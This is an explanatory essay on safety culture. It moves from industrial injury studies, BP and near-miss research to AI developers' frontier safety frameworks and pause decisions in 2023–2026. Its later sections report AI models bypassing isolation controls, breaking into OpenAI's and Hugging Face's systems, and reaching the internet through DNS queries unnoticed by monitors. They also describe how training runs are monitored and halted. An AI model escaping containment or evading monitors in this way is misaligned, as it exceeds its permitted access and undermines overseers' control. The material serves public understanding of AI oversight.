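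Injuries are also rare, which makes them hard to study. In South Korea, *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (2024) covered 5,512 workers, of whom 34 per cent reported a poor safety climate and only 77 had been injured in the past year. If climate made no difference, about 26 of the 77 injured workers would have reported a poor climate. If a poor climate doubled the risk, about 39 would have, so the estimate depends on about 13 people.

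Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A manager who encourages honest reporting may therefore appear to have a more dangerous workplace.

### BP's falling injury rate

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at every level of the company, including cost-cutting. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the panel, and Nancy Leveson was a member.

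The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable and poisonous substances inside the equipment. BP had greatly reduced personal injuries at its American refineries and mistook this for evidence that process safety was under control. The panel noted that other companies measured safety the same way.

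Handrails and safety boots can lower an injury rate even while pipes corrode. A refinery that explodes once in 50 years has ordinary injury figures in the other 49, so a manager who looks only at those figures cannot tell it from a refinery that never explodes.

Five years later, BP had another disaster, in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

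The panel could not find a suitable questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote one with 65 statements. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 people working at BP's five American refineries completed it. The table shows the percentage of operators (the workers who run the equipment) who disagreed with each of three statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
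|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culture here encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 8 | 1 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| After an incident, managers care more about correcting hazards than about blame | 16 | 7 | 46 | 50 | 25 |
| I can challenge refinery managers on process safety without fear | 21 | 14 | 43 | 52 | 16 |

Texas City did badly, but Toledo did worse on all three. Toledo may have had the same weakness and better luck, or the questionnaire may be poor at showing where an explosion is likely. One explosion among five refineries is too little evidence to tell which. A fire at Toledo killed two workers in September 2022, but that was 16 years after the survey, so it is only weak evidence that the survey can predict accidents. The survey also took place 14 months after the Texas City explosion, so workers' answers there may reflect the explosion or the reforms that followed it.

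At Whiting, only 9 per cent of operators thought the culture discouraged them from raising concerns. Two months before the survey, however, the panel's engineers had found a fault in the system protecting a tower there from excess pressure. The tower had eight safety valves, each with a thin disk in front of it designed to burst if the pressure got too high. At seven of the valves, pressure had built up behind the disk, which can stop it from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the high readings in their quarterly logs for two years, but nobody had dealt with them. A survey about speaking up would not detect this failure, because operators had written the problem down but nobody had judged how dangerous it was.

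The panel could not say whether BP was worse than its rivals, because no other company had taken the survey. *The impact of the BP Baker report*, which surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, found that few other companies had taken it two years after the panel's report. The panel also found too little evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. After merging with the oil company Amoco, BP had cut several thousand American jobs, many of them in refining. It typically saw no early harm from such cuts, so it assumed that the refineries still had the skills they needed.

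Evidence from the nuclear industry is somewhat more relevant to major accidents. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a survey of nearly 2,900 staff at almost all American nuclear sites with the plants' safety records. Sites with weaker safety cultures tended to have worse records at the time, but the link with later performance was less clear. The records covered lesser problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, because there were no meltdowns.

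### Coaching supervisors

Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly than surveys because researchers decide who gets the treatment. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, has run trials testing whether supervisors can improve safety by changing how they talk about it. In one, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), he gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to stress that safety had priority over speed. Minor injuries fell in these groups and more workers wore earplugs.

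Zohar and Polachek ran a larger test at a company that made steel and aluminium sections for big structures. It had 364 workers in 26 teams. They randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none, but swapped one team because its supervisor was about to retire and refused to take part.

Students telephoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked about their last conversation with the supervisor. Workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor. Zohar (2014) gives "This job must be completed on time" as an example of a speed message and "Take a break if you're tired" as a safety message. Each of the 13 supervisors then had two sessions, six weeks apart, with a graduate student who had trained for about an hour. In each session, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, the supervisor saw a bar chart of the team's ratings and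 set personal targets.

In teams whose supervisors got feedback, workers' ratings of safety messages rose from 1.84 to 2.78 on a three-point scale, and their ratings of speed messages fell from 2.27 to 1.41. Both ratings changed little in teams whose supervisors got no feedback. Safety climate rose from 3.32 to 3.93 out of 5 with feedback and from 3.19 to 3.29 without it. Two outside consultants, who did not know which teams were in which group, scored protection against hazards in each team's area out of ten. These scores rose from 6.0 to 7.8 with feedback and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 without it.

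This is the best evidence in the field that a supervisor's priorities affect safety, because the researchers chose the teams at random, so earlier injuries cannot explain the difference between them. But the trial covered one company, and the last questionnaires came only six to eight weeks after the coaching. The researchers measured neither injuries nor output, so production may have slowed as safety improved. The published figures also contain an error, since the average rating for teamwork messages was below 1 on a scale that starts at 1.

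The coaching aimed to get supervisors to discuss safety and production together, rather than safety first. For example, a supervisor could name the safety rule that mattered most for the job instead of talking about output and adding a general reminder to be careful. The trial therefore suggests that people can discuss both in one conversation without neglecting safety, at least when the hazard is familiar and a rule exists for it. Engineers who suspect an unknown fault have no rule to name, and the cost to the firm if they are right may matter more for them.

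Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, have since reported similar gains among 520 health care employees in five organisations. Staff gained most when their own supervisors supported the project. The gains were in scores for climate and behaviour, which don't show whether fewer people got hurt.

### How near misses change decisions

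In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses. In one experiment, people read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The versions differed only in how the mission ended. Readers judged the manager almost as favourably when only luck had saved the mission as when it had succeeded without a close call, and more harshly when it had failed.

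In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same chance of damage. The risk worried them less, even though they did not think it was lower.

NASA's managers did not know how likely the shuttle's seals were to fail, so they were not making the mistake of ignoring a known probability. Each safe flight gave them a little information about that risk, but they inferred much more from it than was justified.

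Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later found that people became more cautious after a near miss when they learned that a disaster had almost happened, and less cautious when they learned only that it had not. The managers and engineers who argued about Challenger had described the same damaged seals in these two ways. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, showed photographs of blackened grease, while the managers calculated how much rubber was left.

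Participants in such experiments risk nothing, so they may be bolder than real managers. A study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, partly answers this objection. The airlines' safety improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

### Firms short of money

If firms put cost ahead of safety, injury rates should rise when money is tight. Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel tested this in 2017 with injury records from individual American workplaces. Injury rates were roughly 10% higher at companies that had barely met stock market analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably.

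Companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries, but those that comfortably beat them did not, which is not what one would expect if busy years were raising both profits and injuries without anyone neglecting safety. The companies that just met their forecasts had also given employees more work and made unusually large cuts to spending such as overheads. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where an injury raised the firm's insurance premiums more, which suggests that managers cut less when someone would notice or when injuries cost them more.

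Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) studied cash shortages instead of profit targets. Injury rates rose with a firm's debt and after unexpected cash losses, and fell after unexpected cash gains. Poor management could cause both debt and injuries, so the researchers also looked at changes in cash unrelated to how well a firm was run. Firms with more injuries were worth substantially less, so saving money on safety may have been a mistake even for shareholders.

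By contrast, Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth, and stayed lower, after private-equity firms bought American companies listed on the stock market. The buyer usually borrows much of the price and loads the debt onto the company, which should make injuries more common. The new owners may have managed the workplaces better. Managers who no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts may also have had less reason to skimp on safety, which would fit Caskey and Ozel's result. Private-equity ownership may not be as good for customers, however. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth after private-equity firms bought American nursing homes.

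Studies of airlines are closer to the disasters in the earlier cases, because a crash kills customers and crew together. Nancy Rose (1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. Devra Golbe had earlier found no clear link. Madsen (2013) suggested a reason for the mixed results. Airlines in his data had the most accidents and incidents when their profits were close to their target, not when they were lowest. A small saving matters most to a manager who is about to narrowly miss a target. Caskey and Ozel found much the same pattern, although their data and the kinds of harm were different.

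Recalls are another measure of harm to customers. Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam (2017) found that firms with more debt recalled products more often, and that their recalls were more serious. But a recall also shows that a firm has admitted a defect. By this measure, GM would have looked safe during the ten years it left cars with faulty ignition switches on the road.

Together these studies make it likely that financial pressure somewhat raises the rate of ordinary injuries, but they cannot show how. A firm that employs fewer maintenance workers or asks for more overtime may injure more people without any manager ever comparing a hazard with its cost. The BP refineries are a reason not to assume that the same pressure raises the risk of an explosion by the same amount, or that a firm with few injuries has resisted that pressure.

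### No direct test of decision order

None of these studies recorded when a firm judged a hazard and when it first considered the cost. No published study appears to have compared engineering firms, or teams within one, by which they did first. An experiment to test this would be simple to design. Researchers would give teams of engineers the same file on a faulty part, and tell half of them the repair price at the start and the other half only after they had written down their estimate of the danger. If knowing the price biases people, the first half should report less danger than the second when the repair is expensive.

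Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave students the file of a Texas lawsuit over a road accident and paid them according to the settlement they negotiated. When the students knew which side they were on before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they found out afterwards. Students who already knew their side seem to have read the evidence in its favour.

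Professionals show a similar bias. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) asked about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same criminal offenders for risk. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

These experiments support the argument for writing down the hazard estimate before the price is known. However, engineers already know who employs them, so withholding the price would probably remove less of the bias in a firm than hiding the students' side from them did in the experiments.

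## AI developers, 2023–2026: deciding whether to train and release a model

A firm could withhold the cost of a repair from its engineers until they had written down the danger. AI developers cannot withhold commercial risk in the same way, because part of the risk of being cautious is falling behind a rival's next launch, and everyone in the industry hears about launches.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their models in stages. A model first learns from large amounts of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, often with a computer to run programs on, and software adjusts it to repeat whatever earned a good score. The company's staff start using it before customers do. Along the way, testers check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives people or does things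 nobody asked for. Good tests take weeks, and some bad behavior appears only after long use, so a competitor can release a similar model in the meantime.

### A limit on abilities

AI companies set out their rules for this decision in frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* soon advised every developer to set risk limits in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each limit, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The frameworks were voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

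These are limit rules, but they limit what a model can do, whereas Britain's limits on workplace risk are yearly chances of death. Nobody can yet estimate the chance that a given model will help cause a disaster, but testers can find out whether it can break into a well-protected computer. The companies therefore use the ability as a stand-in for the risk.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" ability until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many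 well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and customers were using it by 11 September.

Crossing the limit therefore did not prevent Astra's release. It required OpenAI to add safeguards and then judge whether they were sufficient. The framework sets no numerical standard for that judgment, which the company's leaders make.

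The table compares the three frameworks, using the 2025 versions for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

| Company | What the limit does | Who decides | Can rivals' conduct relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requires safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
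| Anthropic | Has not forced a pause since February 2026; the company publishes risk reports and safety plans instead | Company leaders; the 2025 policy sent the riskiest cases to the board and a trust that helps to choose it | Yes, a delay depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Obliges the company to draw up a response plan once a model reaches a warning level | Internal safety and compliance councils | Yes, its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

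*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, sets out who approves what at each firm. All the bodies it lists belong to the company that wants to release the model, although some are further from the product than others. OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject. On an American submarine, by contrast, an engineer's refusal of a waiver is final.

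### Rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had added a similar note to its policy in October 2024, reasoning that its own model would add little to the total danger if a rival was about to pass the same limit without equivalent protection.

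A competitor's bad behavior does not make a company's own model safer. The clauses that let a company relax its safety rules after a rival's launch rest instead on the claim that the company's share of the total risk has shrunk. That is a claim about hazards, so it could be honest. But a rival's launch is also when the company has most to gain from relaxing its rules, and OpenAI itself decides whether its four conditions for doing so hold. The FAA, by contrast, would not let Boeing remove a sensor because Airbus had removed one.

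On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety work, reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers to examine the reports and has a separate appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

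Time magazine reported that Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only if its leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. On a plain reading, Anthropic would have no duty to delay if it were in second place, however dangerous its model. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* objects that the old pledge was categorical, whereas the new one depends on the judgement of the people it would restrain. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

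### Would one firm's pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that if one developer stopped while others trained models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

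Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies are building powerful models. A careful one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and two careless ones have a 3 per cent chance each. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 6.9 per cent. If the careful company stops and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to 5.9 per cent. Stopping would increase the total risk only if it raised each rival's chance from 3 per cent to more than about 3.5 per cent.

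The companies' case therefore depends on how a careful firm affects the others, not on the size of its own share. A careful firm may raise standards by publishing safety research and showing lawmakers what is feasible, and that influence would fade if it fell behind. It may also make rivals hurry, in which case its departure would lower the risk they pose. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic is a strong competitor, so it very likely has some influence on the speed of the race.

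Critics mostly focus on Anthropic's promises instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. A promise to stop is useful because it holds when stopping is expensive, so dropping it because of the expense removes most of its value, even if the firm's reasoning about overall risk is correct.

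Mowshowitz writes that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. The critics also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. This weakens the argument about Anthropic's influence on its rivals, because a firm that drops a promise sets them a poor example. It is still unclear what other laboratories would do if Anthropic stopped.

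A shared rule would remove the dilemma, and several companies now ask for one. All the leading developers signed a letter about "pacing" the frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic kept building. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might seek a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI later proposed requiring every laboratory to show that its safeguards work before passing a series of agreed limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It left open where the first limit would lie and how a company would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

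### OpenAI stops training twice

While the companies debated whether any of them could risk pausing, OpenAI suspended access to a model built for long tasks, which a limited number of its staff had been using. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company used what it learned to write new tests, as it explained in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

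The same month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to see their full ability. The models bypassed the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

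On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one under stricter rules. It had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that the safeguards worked.

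The company also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Automated monitors watch each run and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches, and in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this text does not always reflect what the model is doing.

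On 20 September another research model got onto the internet. While working on a search task in an environment with no intended connection, it sent questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's technical report, monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person was examining it three minutes later. Under the August rule, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes unless someone could clear the alert. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. A later review found that the monitors had missed earlier attempts by the same route.

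OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company told the Associated Press it would resume only when "confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Forkast adds that the company decided to restart the training from scratch to get rid of the model's tendency to misbehave.

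Both pauses were expensive, and OpenAI made them without an order from any regulator. But they came after its models had reached outside systems, so OpenAI was returning to putting technical risk ahead of commercial risk after failing to do so. The August decision to hold back the largest run is better evidence of putting the hazard first, because OpenAI wanted proof before it started. The pauses also count against the claim that a company that stops alone will be ruined, since OpenAI still had one of the strongest models on the market in November. However, a two-week pause is weak evidence of what a year-long one would do.

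### The reviews that followed

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wanted structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, and hoped these would eventually become safety cases like those used in the offshore oil industry. It conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already urged governments to encourage companies to write and share such cases, and Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute had argued for them in *Safety Cases*.

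OpenAI then stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training, and it now has teams of its own models try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists some of their successes, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. *Control Room*, another OpenAI publication, describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the system itself goes down, which addresses the failure of 20 September.

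OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes two safety reviews that a model and its safeguards must pass, one before the model moves from research to use by staff and another before it reaches customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company said it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself time to reach its safety standards. OpenAI staff can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

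A review between stages is close to what Lord Cullen wanted after Piper Alpha, which was for the company to argue that its plans were safe before going ahead. But an oil platform could not operate until HSE had accepted its safety case, whereas OpenAI both writes and accepts its own. A laboratory that has already promised a model to customers could also start by assuming the model is safe and write its documents to support that, as the makers of the Nimrod safety case did.

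OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. That month, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

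### Accounts from outside and from people who left

Earlier reports suggest that, before these reviews existed, a developer could commit to a launch before it knew whether the model was safe. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had sent invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process", one of them told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months with a new model now had days. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. That may be true, because a week of automated tests can cover more than a month of manual ones, but it does not help with behaviour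 that takes months to appear.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just lost an argument over resources and soon joined Anthropic, so he was not a neutral witness, but people who stay have more reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had promised "safety drills" to test how the company would cope with an emergency, and *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised them as good for the company's culture. A realistic drill should reveal the kind of weakness seen in the shutdown failure of September 2026.

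METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models, had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or while staff are using it. The events of 2026 supported this argument, since the models that escaped were still in testing or development. The law is slowly starting to address this risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to released models, but only in some cases to models used internally.

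METR also examined Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had also claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their instructions was low. METR's October review agreed, as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

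If METR is right, the reason Anthropic's models were safe in July will disappear as the models improve. Similarly, the shuttle's seals had held in warm weather, and managers took this as evidence that the joint itself was sound. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the withheld material, because otherwise the public report would have seemed more reassuring than METR thought was justified.

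Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than ordinary consumer products or company accounts, and warned against letting developers go on "checking their own homework". They want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models perform, and to review its safety culture regularly and in depth. They propose four levels of assurance, of which the best current practice reaches the first and the top two are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would gain from more audits, but Boeing's record supports their doubts about companies that assess themselves.

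European rules come closest to making culture a formal requirement. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists signs of such a culture, including leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel able to raise concerns. The IAEA's advisers drew up a similar list in 1991. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a guide to how its practices match the code. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they release it, but they write the criteria themselves. Staff may also feel free to report a problem that nobody then assesses, as happened at BP's refineries.

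### How far the lessons of aviation carry over

AI companies have borrowed safety cases, staged reviews and incident reports from older industries, but they lack some of what made those tools work. An aircraft engineer who grades a failure as "major" or "catastrophic" can consult a table for how rare it has to be, but AI developers have no such table. A safety case also covers a system only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but a general-purpose model has no single context, since a customer may use it to write a letter one day and to run a company's computers the next.

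Tests also provide weaker evidence of safety than they seem to. If a model never tries to break out in 1,000 test tasks, a laboratory can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would try in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. At that rate, there could still be up to 3,000 attempts over a million training tasks, and one success may be enough. Even this limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in training as in the tests, and that nobody changes it in between.

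A submarine that passes its SUBSAFE review stays much the same for years, but Brundage and colleagues think an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically when the system changes. Neither the United States nor the European Union has an equivalent of the FAA or the NRC that must approve a model before a company releases it, so nobody outside the company can refuse to let it speed up until it improves, as the FAA did with Boeing's production.

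AI developers can reasonably say that nobody could yet write an honest safety case to aviation's standards, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to go ahead. Thiokol, GM and Boeing all treated weak evidence about a hazard as a reason to carry on. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear practice, recommends doing the risk work before the final training run, when changes cost least. A company can do this without measuring the hazard exactly, but it needs to decide what evidence would make it stop before it learns how good the model is.

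In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies overstate how new their problem is. They say people at NASA and elsewhere knew of the hazards behind past disasters but did not act on them for social and economic reasons. They see the same conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". They also reject talk of risk from future AI as speculation that distracts from present harm. Incidents in which models broke out of laboratories and into other companies' systems have since undermined that part of their argument, but they support the rest of it, because many of the failures were in configuration, monitoring and speed of response.

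Kroll and colleagues mainly warn that companies may respond with audits, documents and new safety posts that become rituals nobody checks for results. They also object to treating safety as a problem that the right product could solve. In their view it takes "continual effort and activity, management and repair", so a company cannot install a safety culture, as OpenAI installed its Control Room, and then rely on it. They recommend senior safety staff, honest self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", meaning people who habitually look for what is wrong. A laboratory can appoint such people quickly, but it will not know whether it listens to them until a rival is about to launch.
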